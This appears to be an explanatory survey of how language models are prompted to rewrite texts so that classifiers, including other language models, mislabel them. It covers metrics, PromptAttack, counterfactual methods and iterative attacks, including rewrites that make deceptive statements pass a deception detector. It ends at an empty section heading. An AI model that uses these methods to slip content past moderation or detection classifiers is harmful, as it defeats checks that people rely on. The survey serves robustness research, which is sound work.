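# Adversarial text written by language models to move an input toward the opposite label: methods, and limits as a test of classifier robustness

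## What counts as adversarial text, and what a changed label means

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered so that a text classifier gives it the wrong label. A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate for an email, toxic or acceptable for a comment, and positive or negative for a review. Spam filters and comment moderation rely on classifiers, so some people have a motive to evade them, and researchers have a reason to test how easily that can be done. The classifier being tested is called the victim classifier.

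Early attacks on text mostly made small mechanical edits, such as adding a typing error or swapping in a synonym. Language models trained on enormous amounts of text can now write fluently and follow instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can give one a review and ask for a version that the classifier will get wrong. A model used this way is a rewriter. The victim, meaning the classifier under attack, can be a language model too. Older classifiers, such as those built on BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018), learn each task from labelled examples. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacks a newer kind, in which a general language model receives a description of the task along with the text and answers in words, which the system maps to a label.

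An attacker can ask a language model to reword a text without changing its meaning, to move it toward the opposite label, or to produce a text that really has the opposite label. A changed classifier output is an error only if it differs from the rewritten text's true label, which is the label a competent reader would give that text, regardless of the original's label. For example, if the model turns a glowing review into a scathing one and the classifier's output changes from "positive" to "negative", the classifier is correct.

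### The standard definition

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on image classifiers by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025). Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) describe the standard example in *Elephant in the Room*. Someone adds noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier confidently labels it "gibbon". This is clearly an error, because the picture still shows a panda.

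The definition has two conditions. Write $f(x)$ for the victim's prediction on a text $x$, $O(x)$ for the true label, and $x'$ for the altered text. Starting from a text that the victim gets right, $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad O(x') = O(x).$$

A rewrite that changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label is a meaning-preserving attack. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines adversarial text by these two conditions and also requires that the rewrite, $x'$, come from a set of permitted edits.

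$O$ is hard to obtain because a person has to read the text and judge its label. Most attacks use a similarity score instead. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms and requires only that the prediction change and that the similarity between old and new text stay above a threshold. This substitute is usually safe for images with faint noise, because a picture that looks almost the same shows the same animal. Xu and colleagues point out that similar texts may not share a label, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving every other word unchanged. They note that without a separate condition on the label, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" could count as a successful attack.

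A more basic difficulty is that text cannot be changed as gradually as an image, where a pixel can become one per cent brighter. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each as a vector, called an embedding. A slight change to that vector usually produces one that matches no token, which is an obstacle for gradient-based methods adapted from image attacks. The smallest possible edit changes a whole character or token, which may be the one that determines the correct label.

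Keeping a text's meaning is also not quite the same as keeping its label, because which edits matter depends on the question put to the classifier. Jin and colleagues describe a task in which the classifier must say whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid with a red hat who runs, but "a girl is running" does not. The same swap would leave most film reviews as favourable as before. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the meaning changes but the label does not. They replace "great" with "bad" in a sentence that praises the weather and then proposes going out for some fun. The conclusion that "we should have some outdoor activities" still follows, because it rests on the proposal alone.

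### One review, four outcomes

An invented review reads, "The plot is thin, but I left the cinema happy." A reader would call it positive, and we assume the victim classifier does too. The table gives four possible rewrites with invented predictions.

| Rewrite | True label | Prediction | Is the victim right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is thin, but I left the cinema happy. | positive (kept) | positive (kept) | yes |
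| The plot is thin, but I walked out of the cinema happy. | positive (kept) | negative (changed) | no |
| The plot is thin, and I left the cinema unhappy. | negative (changed) | negative (changed) | yes |
| The plot is thin, and I was happy to leave the cinema. | negative (changed) | positive (kept) | no |

People often "walk out" of films they hate, so a classifier that relies on the phrase could plausibly misclassify a review by a happy viewer who merely walked out of the building. That review is a true adversarial example, because the prediction changes while the viewer's opinion stays the same. Changing "happy" to "unhappy" also changes the prediction, but it should, because the opinion has changed too. If the viewer is instead "happy to leave", the review becomes negative but the classifier still labels it positive, an error that is missed by checking only for changed predictions.

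Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, lay out the same four combinations and count only one as a successful attack, the one where the label stays the same and the prediction changes. In their example, "best screen work" may become "top screen work" but not "worst screen work". An automatic tally has no access to the true label of the changed text, so it compares the prediction with the original label. It would therefore record the "unhappy" review as a success for the attacker and the "happy to leave" review as a success for the classifier, which is backwards in both cases. For one word-swapping attack, BAE, Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 99.6%, which fell to 11.7% after human judges checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

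### Too sensitive, or not sensitive enough

A classifier can fail by reacting to a change that does not affect the correct label, as with "walked out", or by ignoring one that does, as with "happy to leave". Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, and named inputs that exploit the second weakness "invariance-based adversarial examples". They built networks that can also run backwards, from internal values to an image, which let them combine the class scores of one picture with the remaining content of another. The resulting images looked entirely different from the first picture but had exactly the same scores for all 1,000 classes.

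In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier that gives every input the same label. It is useless, but perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no edit can change its prediction. For example, if a review classifier always predicts "positive", no attack on a positive review can succeed.

Real classifiers can keep the same prediction even when an edit changes the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied handwritten digits, where altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. They tested a model that was proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images under any change within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit,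 to change which digit they showed. The model agreed with human labellers on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the same prediction even for edits that changed the correct label.

Their explanation is about distance, and it also applies to text. A similarity measure may place an edit that reverses the label closer to the original than one that preserves it. For example, replacing "happy" with "unhappy" may count as a smaller change than a thorough paraphrase. A classifier that keeps its answer the same only for very small changes may then fail on the paraphrase. Extending that range to cover the paraphrase would make the classifier miss the change to "unhappy" as well. A measure that always ordered such pairs correctly would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any new input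 by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A similarity threshold can therefore be little more than a rough substitute for the true label.

Chen and colleagues found the same tension in text, and call the two kinds of adversarial example "fickle" and "obstinate". They trained BERT to keep its answer when synonyms replaced words, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But they also tested attacks that swapped one word for its antonym and counted as successful when the prediction stayed the same. The success rate of these attacks rose from 56% to 63% for BERT, and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa, a related model. An antonym does not always change the true label, as the weather example shows, so the absolute figures probably overstate the errors, but this does not easily explain the rise.

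Researchers can also look for the second failure without attacking a model. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test items that typically change the correct label. They call collections of these counterfactual texts contrast sets, and describe them as "almost the methodological opposite" of adversarial examples. The experts worked without consulting a model, so that the edits would not be tailored to one model's quirks. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were probably not just confusing. BERT got both members of a pair right in 77.8% of cases. These figures leave almost no room for pairs with two errors, so in most of the remaining pairs BERT must have given both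 versions the same label. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets can reveal a misplaced boundary but cannot confirm a correct one.

### Success rates and what they divide by

Two numbers dominate the literature. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack produces a text counted as misclassified. With $y$ for the original label and # for "the number of",

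$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\}}{\#\{x : f(x) = y\}}.$$

Robust accuracy is accuracy after the attack has altered the inputs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') = y\}}{\#\{x\}}.$$

In this version, texts that the victim misclassified before the attack also count as errors. Suppose a test set has 200 reviews and the victim labels 160 correctly, an accuracy of 80%. The attack changes the prediction on 120 of those 160. Its success rate is 120/160, or 75%, and robust accuracy is 40/200, or 20%. Robust accuracy equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.8 × 0.25. Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which works out to a success rate of about 87%.

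Papers use different denominators. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) divides by the number of correctly classified texts, as above. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the size of the whole test set, which would turn the 75% into 60%. Robust accuracy is also called "after-attack accuracy" or, in *RL-ATTACK* (2026), "post-attack accuracy".

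Both formulas use $y$, the original label, where the definition requires the true label of the altered text. Suppose readers check the altered reviews and find that the true label has changed in 30 of the 120 apparent successes. Only 90 are then valid successes, and the success rate drops to 56%. Suppose they also find that the true label has changed in 10 of the 40 reviews with an unchanged prediction. The victim is then right about 30 of the successes and 30 of the failures, or 60 of the 200 texts, so its accuracy against the true labels is 30% instead of 20%. With other numbers, the correction could lower the accuracy.

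Tramèr and colleagues define robust error by the worst permitted change to each input, but an experiment reports only the worst change that one attack found. If the labels are correct, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack can make it much too high. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports an example from document retrieval, in which a defence seemed to reduce attack success much more when the search for harmful edits was short than when it was longer and wider.

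### What the attacker can see

An attack's strength also depends on the attacker's access to the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers study white-box attacks mainly because, as NIST explains, they test a system against the worst case.

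With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the classifier's output, which sometimes includes a score, such as "positive, 0.91". If replacing "thin" with "flimsy" lowers the score to 0.74, the attacker knows the edit helped, even though the label doesn't change. TextFooler uses these scores to decide which words to replace first. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the score for the correct label falls, and starts with the words whose deletion lowers it most. Against BERT, the attack took an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

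Often the victim returns only a label. If swapping in "thin" or "flimsy" leaves the label at "positive", the attacker cannot tell whether either word came close to changing it. *Learning to Attack* (2020) adds the blind attacker, who gets no information from the victim at all. Sultana and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only labels and may not know which model produced them. A rewriter can work under these conditions because it has already learned how people express praise, complaint or a sales pitch. The attacker directs it mainly through the instruction.

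## How the rewriting instruction is written

An attacker instructs a language model in a few lines of ordinary text, and small differences in wording determine the kind of rewrite it produces. In the earlier example, readers and the victim classifier both label the review "The plot is thin, but I left the cinema happy" as positive, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it negative. The table gives three invented instructions, each with a rewrite that a model might plausibly produce.

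| Name | Instruction | Possible result | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | Keep the meaning unchanged, but make a classifier label this review negative. | The plot is thin, but I walked out of the cinema happy. | positive |
| Shifting | Make this review sound more negative. | The plot is thin, but I left the cinema happy enough. | open to dispute |
| Counterfactual | Change as few words as possible so that this review is negative. | The plot is thin, and I left the cinema unhappy. | negative |

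If the victim labels all three reviews negative, an automatic tally counts three successes, but only the first is clearly a mistake by the victim. "Happy enough" is faint praise, and readers would disagree about whether that review is positive, so nobody can mark the victim's label right or wrong with much confidence.

### Same meaning, different label

A meaning-preserving instruction can be as short as one sentence. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024), a paper on defending language models against adversarial attacks, gives an example in which the rewriter must produce a sentence that "keeps the same semantic meaning" as the original but receives a different label.

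Any text that meets both conditions is by definition one the victim misclassifies, so a good classifier leaves few such texts and a perfect one leaves none. Many texts meet only the second condition, since every sincerely negative review does. A rewriter has been trained on a vast number of negative reviews and can easily produce another, but it usually has no information about which texts a particular victim misclassifies. The easiest way to get a different label is therefore to change the meaning.

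Suppose a rewriter returns 100 versions of positive reviews, of which 80 are still positive and 20 have become negative despite the instruction. If the victim classifier labels 95% of each group correctly, it labels 19 of the negative reviews and 4 of the positive ones "negative". These count as 23 successes, but only the 4 that are still positive (17%) are valid. With a victim that is right 99% of the time, the count falls only to about 21, but the valid share drops to about 4%. As the classifier improves, the success rate comes to measure mostly how often the rewriter fails to follow the instruction.

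The usual instruction, that a text "should be classified as negative", is also ambiguous because it does not specify the classifier. If the classifier is a competent reader, the instruction contradicts the requirement to keep the text's original positive meaning. The two requirements are compatible if the classifier is a fallible program, but the rewriter then has to guess that program's weaknesses.

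### PromptAttack

In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) turned the meaning-preserving instruction into a template called PromptAttack. The same language model writes the altered text and then classifies it in a separate request.

The template has three components. The "original input" contains the text and its correct label. The "attack objective" is to write a new text that keeps the same meaning but belongs to another class. If a task has more than two labels, the objective lists all the wrong ones. The "attack guidance" specifies one permitted type of edit and includes an instruction to return only the new sentence.

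The conference version of the paper (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example. A reviewer complains that "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll". The guidance allows at most two extraneous characters at the end of the sentence. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, added ":)" and then labelled the result positive. Most readers would take the smile as sarcasm, so that label is probably wrong. But a smile is hardly extraneous in a test of sentiment, because it expresses the target label.

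The researchers wrote nine of these guidance lines, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. The table shows how often each one succeeded against GPT-3.5, first averaged over six test sets and then on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The other sets include tasks such as judging whether two questions are duplicates or whether one sentence follows from another. "With examples" means the prompt also contained five pairs of sentences demonstrating the edit.

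| Permitted edit | Average | Average, with examples | SST-2 | SST-2, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put typing errors in up to two words | 10.1% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Change up to two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| Add up to two stray characters at the end | 8.9% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Delete up to two words that add no meaning | 5.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
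| Add up to two neutral words | 9.7% | 13.4% | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Append a meaningless handle, such as @fasuv3 | 13.7% | 15.2% | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 9.6% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| Change the syntax | 11.8% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 48.9% |

Synonym replacement had the lowest success rate, about 3%. TextFooler's synonym swaps succeeded far more often, though against a different model, BERT. Much of the gap probably comes from the search, since TextFooler uses the victim model's scores to guide many attempts, whereas each PromptAttack instruction produces only one.

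Rewriters also follow such guidance loosely. In one example that Xu, Kong and colleagues present as a synonym replacement, the model changes "this just felt like it did" to "this just simply felt like it did". It has added a word instead of replacing one, and the table lists adding a word as a separate entry.

The five examples helped most with paraphrase and syntax changes, and almost entirely on film reviews. The success rate of syntax changes rose from 17.6% to 48.9% on SST-2, the film review set, but changed by less than three percentage points on each of the other five test sets. The examples may have taught GPT-3.5 to write more deceptive paraphrases of opinions. Or they may have led it to rewrite more freely, in ways that sometimes changed the opinion. The automatic similarity filter would not necessarily have caught such changes, because it limited the share of altered words only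 for character and word edits.

The examples made the attack less successful with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Average success against the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50.8% to 40.1%. Its rewrites tended to be two sentences joined by an arrow, because the prompt laid out its example pairs that way, and the filter rejected many of them.

The largest gain came from making nine attempts. For each text, PromptAttack collects one rewrite per guidance line, tests them all on the victim and keeps the successful one most similar to the original. No single line succeeded more than 17% of the time on average against GPT-3.5, but trying all nine raised the success rate to 42.5% without examples and 48.34% with them. On SST-2 the figure was 75.23%. If the nine attempts were independent, the SST-2 rates in the last column would combine to about 90%, so the successes overlap, with several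 edits working on some reviews and none working on others.

Xu, Kong and colleagues compare these results with AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial texts built by other researchers against BERT-type models. AdvGLUE misled GPT-3.5 on 25.51% of texts on average and on 33.04% in SST-2. Its successor, AdvGLUE++, built against open language models, had a rate of 6.64%. PromptAttack reached 48.34%, but the comparison favours it, because it had nine tries at the model under test, while the AdvGLUE texts were written for other models. With only one guidance line, PromptAttack's rate would have been lower than AdvGLUE's. Its advantage in speed is clearer. The conference version estimates 2 seconds per text, against 50 for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++.

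The transfer results give little support to the idea, suggested by the paper's title, that a model has a special ability to find its own weak spots. When the researchers tested Llama 2 on the texts written against GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 48.3% to 64.9% on the 7-billion-parameter version and 73.8% on the 13-billion-parameter version. Texts that succeed against every model may be difficult, or their correct label may have changed, and the success rate is the same in both cases.

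Victim models of this type also receive an instruction, which describes the classification task, and its wording affects how often an attack succeeds. Xu, Kong and colleagues averaged their results over four versions of this description. On one set of sentence pairs, the best-of-nine attack fooled Llama 2 7B on 51% of texts under one description and 94% under another. All these figures are for models from 2023.

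### Leaving the other label out of the request

One way to ease the conflict is to stop telling the rewriter that the label should change. Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, split the job into smaller requests. A language model first paraphrases the text, then follows instructions to alter the words that most affect the victim classifier's prediction by swapping in synonyms, misspelling them or placing neutral words beside them. Each edit is meant to preserve the opinion, and the victim's scores determine where to apply it. On two sentiment tasks, the method fooled the classifiers 29% to 85% more than the best earlier methods compared, and preserved meaning about as well.

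In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) used an even milder request, telling the model that it was a "robustness checker" and asking for minimal changes that would make a text more challenging without changing its correct label. The victim, a compressed version of BERT called DistilBERT, correctly labelled 93.4% of the original film reviews, 92.7% of GPT-4's versions and 95.4% of those from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-4o had been asked to preserve the label and given no information about the victim, and it seems to have made the reviews clearer.

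Weaker rewriters appeared to do better. DistilBERT's accuracy fell to 84.8% on reviews from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and it was also 84.8% on reviews edited by human experts. But the experts changed about 14% of the characters, while Llama 2 changed 58%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had no people check the labels of the generated texts, so some of Llama 2's "challenging" reviews may simply express an opinion that doesn't match their label, or no clear opinion.

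### Moving a text toward the other label

Under a shifting instruction, the rewriter only has to make the text look more like the other class. It doesn't have to keep exactly the same meaning or produce a text that has the opposite label. Whether this is a fair test depends on what the label describes.

For some tasks the label is a fact about the world, so rewording the text can't change it. A false account of someone's weekend stays false however sincere it sounds. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) studies rewrites that make deceptive statements appear truthful to a person or a classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models rewrote truthful statements to appear deceptive to a trained classifier, and deceptive statements to appear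 truthful. The instruction also required them to keep the meaning, the grammar and a natural style.

Each model in the 2026 experiment had up to ten attempts at rewriting each of 330 statements. Every new prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback on them. For each statement, the researchers chose a random temperature between 0.1 and 1.0 and kept it the same for all attempts. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. A rewrite can sound completely different from the original and still count as a success, provided it makes the same claims.

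The tone of a news article can likewise be changed without changing whether the article is true. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrites each article in a positive, a negative and a neutral tone, with instructions to keep every factual detail and add no new claims. If the model follows these instructions, a fake-news detector that changes its answer has reacted to tone. The same rewrites would be useless for attacking a sentiment classifier, which is supposed to respond to tone.

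A review's sentiment label describes how the text reads, with no hidden fact of this sort behind it, so making a review sound more negative tends to make it more negative. Suppose a rewriter replaces "happy" in the example with "happy enough", then "not unhappy", then "more relieved than happy". Of ten readers, perhaps all ten would call the original positive, but only seven would say so of the first rewrite, five of the second and two of the third. An attacker who stops as soon as the victim classifier's label changes will collect texts just past its decision boundary. In a good classifier, that boundary lies near the point where most readers stop calling the text positive. The attack therefore tends to end on the texts that divide readers most, and the tally counts each of them as an error.

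When readers disagree about a text, a majority vote would give it a label with little meaning. If six readers say "positive" and four say "negative", a classifier that outputs "negative" matches the judgment of four competent people. A fairer test could leave such texts out, or compare the classifier's confidence with the split among readers.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) shows how the strength of a shift affects what the results mean. The task is to recognise what kind of help a user wants. GPT-4o rewrote the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions, to resemble requests for computer code, using a separate prompt for each of three levels. The easy level changed vocabulary, the medium level structure and the hard level the whole genre. Human readers were still supposed to recognise the problems as mathematics.

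| Victim | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Small trained classifier | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

The table gives the share of problems that each victim model still classified as mathematics. At the easy level, the small classifier almost certainly made real errors, because GPT-5 had no trouble with the same texts. According to the paper, coding vocabulary pushed the problems across the boundary that the classifier had learned. The hard level is more difficult to interpret, because GPT-5's drop to 64% may mean that the disguise was good or that some problems had become what a reasonable person would call coding tasks. The researchers used the two GPT-5 models to check that the levels increased in difficulty, but the same pattern would have appeared if the correct labels had become more debatable at each level.

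### Asking for the other label outright

PromptAttack's objective would almost be a request for counterfactual text if its first condition were removed. However, researchers usually generate counterfactuals for other purposes: to explain a classifier's decision by showing what would have had to be different for it to decide otherwise, or to provide extra training data.

In a typical prompt for film and product reviews, *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to make the smallest change that reverses the sentiment while "preserving the structure and meaning as much as possible". The sample answer changes "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". An instruction to reverse the sentiment and preserve the meaning would contradict itself, but "as much as possible" lets the model change whatever part of the meaning carries the label.

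The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of $n$ texts for which the prediction changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x') \neq f(x)\}}{n}.$$

If the victim labelled all the originals correctly, the flip rate is calculated the same way as the attack success rate, but it means something different. When the rewrite is a true counterfactual, a flip is the correct answer. A failure to flip may mean that the rewriter left the opinion unchanged or that the victim missed the change. The overlap can be confusing because BAE, a word-swapping attack whose success rate collapsed once people checked the meaning, is also used as a baseline for generating counterfactuals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that it has a flip rate of 79.6% on film reviews.

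A second measure is how much the rewriter changed the text. A common version is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. In the example, changing "but I left the cinema happy" to "and I left the cinema unhappy" takes five edits out of 48 characters, a distance of 0.10.

### Finding the decisive words first

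*Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) breaks the decision of where to make a minimal edit into three requests. The model first names general features behind the label, such as tone or ambiguity, and then lists the words in the text that express those features. Finally, it changes as few of those words as it can to change the label, and the prompt adds that "it is okay if the semantic meaning of the original text is altered". *Truth or Twist* (2025), a later paper on judging such rewrites, lists this method as FLARE.

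The researchers tested 250 film reviews, with DistilBERT as the classifier under attack, and removed the steps one at a time. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, a direct request flipped 59% of predictions. Listing the words first raised this to 79%, and naming the general features before the words raised it to 86%. For text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, the three figures were 95.4%, 95.8% and 97.2%. The extra steps therefore helped GPT-3.5 much more than text-davinci-003, which rarely failed with a direct request.

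FIZLE, the main method in the 2024 paper by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, keeps only the word-listing step. They compared this "guided" version with a direct request on seven rewriters. These are the results for film reviews, again with DistilBERT as the victim:

| Rewriter | Direct: flip rate | Direct: edit distance | Words first: flip rate | Words first: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 0.24 | 78.5% | 0.13 |
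| GPT-4 | 99.6% | 0.23 | 97.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 0.56 | 93.6% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0.64 | 98.6% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 0.68 | 76.6% | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.7% | 0.72 | 51.1% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.52 | 91.0% | 0.45 |

Listing the words first made the edits smaller for every rewriter, but it lowered the flip rate for five of the seven and raised it only for GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2. The GPT-3.5 figures match those from the FLARE experiment to the second decimal place, so they are probably from the same runs and not an independent confirmation.

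Asking for "minimal" changes was also a weak constraint. When given that instruction directly, GPT-4o altered more than half of the characters in a typical review. GPT-4 with the word list came close to the human experts' edit distance of 0.14. A nearly perfect flip rate is less impressive when the model has in effect written a new review. For example, Polyjuice, an older generator based on GPT-2, flipped 97% of predictions, but its edit distance of 0.88 left very little of the original text.

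Sentiment is easy to flip because a few adjectives often determine the label. On AG News, which sorts articles into world, sports, business and science, the three-step method flipped only 37% of predictions with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 had too many labels to choose from, since the prompt did not specify a target. FIZLE's prompt names the target label, but GPT-3.5 still flipped only 31% with the word list and 49% without it. The bigger obstacle may be that changing an article's topic requires changing the events it reports. GPT-4o's direct rewrites flipped 90%, but their average embedding similarity to the originals was only 0.41.

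### Measured importance and worked examples

Another weakness of the word list is that the rewriter may include "important" words that do not occur in the text. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ran FIZLE on AG News with Llama 3 8B, and this happened for 64.5% of the articles.

The first remedy, ZeroCF, uses a classifier to choose the words for the prompt. A BERT model labels the text, and a standard attribution method estimates how much each word contributed to that label. One such method, LIME, removes words and measures how the prediction changes, while others use gradients. The prompt then lists the highest-scoring words for the rewriter.

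FitCF, the full method, adds worked examples to the prompt without needing a person to write them. It groups the texts in a dataset by similarity, picks some from the centre of each group and has ZeroCF write a counterfactual for each. BERT then labels these counterfactuals, and only those that change its prediction go into the prompt.

On film-review sentences, FIZLE already flipped 95.5% of labels with Llama 3 8B, which left little room for improvement. ZeroCF flipped between 94% and 99.5%, depending on the attribution method, and FitCF between 99.8% and 100%. On AG News, the same model's flip rate also barely changed, but its edits became smaller. The number of word edits divided by the length of the original fell from 0.61 with FIZLE to between 0.27 and 0.39 with ZeroCF, and to about 0.2 with FitCF. The model seems to have learned what a small edit looks like from the demonstrations rather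 than from the word "minimal".

Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from Alibaba, was surprisingly poor at changing topics. On AG News, FIZLE flipped 21.5% of its predictions, ZeroCF 17% to 25%, and FitCF 39% to 77%. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues removed parts of FitCF in turn and found that the number of demonstrations mattered most. The same model wrote and labelled each text, so a low flip rate could mean that it changed the text too little or that it tended to repeat its first label even when the text had changed.

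### Trying again until the label changes

All these methods give the rewriter one attempt per text. iFlip, the method in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), allows more. The rewriter generates a counterfactual, and the victim classifies it. If the victim assigns the target label, the process stops. Otherwise, the rewriter revises its failed attempt using feedback, which can be the victim's confidence, a list of influential words, or the rewriter's own written critique.

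On film reviews, with BERT as the target classifier and OLMo2-7B, a small open model, as the rewriter, FIZLE's direct request flipped 58.5% of predictions. iFlip with written critiques flipped 98.4%, and its texts were also more similar to the originals (0.82 against 0.58). With the much larger LLaMA3.3-70B as the rewriter, FIZLE flipped 92.4% and iFlip 99.6%. Over all tasks and rewriters, the researchers report that iFlip's flip rates were 78.8% higher than those of three earlier methods, while similarity was 4.95% lower.

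The feedback itself accounts for little of this. The table shows OLMo2-7B's flip rates when Wang, Wang and Feldhus varied the feedback it received between attempts. The last column covers sentence pairs, where the rewriter edits the first sentence to change its logical relation to the second.

| Information between attempts | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% |
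| Randomly chosen "important" words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% |
| Influential words, by the SHAP method | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% |
| Victim's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% |
| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% |

Repeated attempts without any information already succeed on 96.4% of film reviews. This is unsurprising, since three independent tries at FIZLE's rate of 58.5% per attempt would succeed 93% of the time. On the sentence pairs, random words did better than any real signal, plausibly because any list of words, even a meaningless one, pushes the rewriter to edit somewhere new. Pointing to the most influential words rather than the least influential did raise the flip rate by about 1% and reduce the amount of editing by 11%.

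Stopping at the first success also matters, because when the researchers let the process continue, later revisions sometimes undid a label change that an earlier one had achieved.

iFlip calls a counterfactual "valid" if the victim gives it the target label. Nothing in the loop requires the opinion to have changed. Suppose OLMo2-7B keeps failing to reverse a review and then, on the fourth try, happens on a phrase like "walked out" that misleads BERT. The loop stops and files the text as a valid counterfactual, although it is a true adversarial example. PromptAttack can make the opposite mistake, by counting a real change of opinion as a successful deception. Both methods generate several texts and let the victim pick, so the wording of the instruction affects which kind of text is more common in the results but cannot guarantee that every one is of that kind.

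### When the rewriter explains its own decision

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both rewriter and victim, as PromptAttack does, but with a counterfactual instruction. The model labels a text, edits it minimally so that its own label should change, and then labels the result. In the paper's sample prompt, the model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative, changes it to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and labels the new version as positive.

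The September 2026 study covers ten open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Model size made the biggest difference. On film reviews, Llama models flipped their own label 3% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. Across the study's two tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

The researchers also compared three versions of the rewriting instruction. Making the request in the same conversation as the first classification gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. Having the model list the decisive words first, as in FIZLE, gave the smallest edits in 15 of 20, but its effect on the flip rate was mixed. On film reviews, it raised the flip rate for six of the ten models compared with the plain request, but lowered it for the three largest Qwen models, from 94%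 to 83% for the largest.

Listing words first also brought the edits closer to the passages human annotators had marked as decisive. Kalyvas and colleagues warn against taking this as insight into the model. Asking for important words will produce plausible ones, but if changing them flips the label less often, the model probably had not relied on them.

The smallest Llama model shows that a low flip rate doesn't necessarily mean robustness. It changed about half of the characters in the average review and still gave the new version its original label 97% of the time. It may have rewritten the reviews without reversing the opinion, or it may give nearly every review the same label. In an attack experiment that counted changed predictions, this model would have appeared the most robust of the ten.

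## What sampling temperature does to the rewrites

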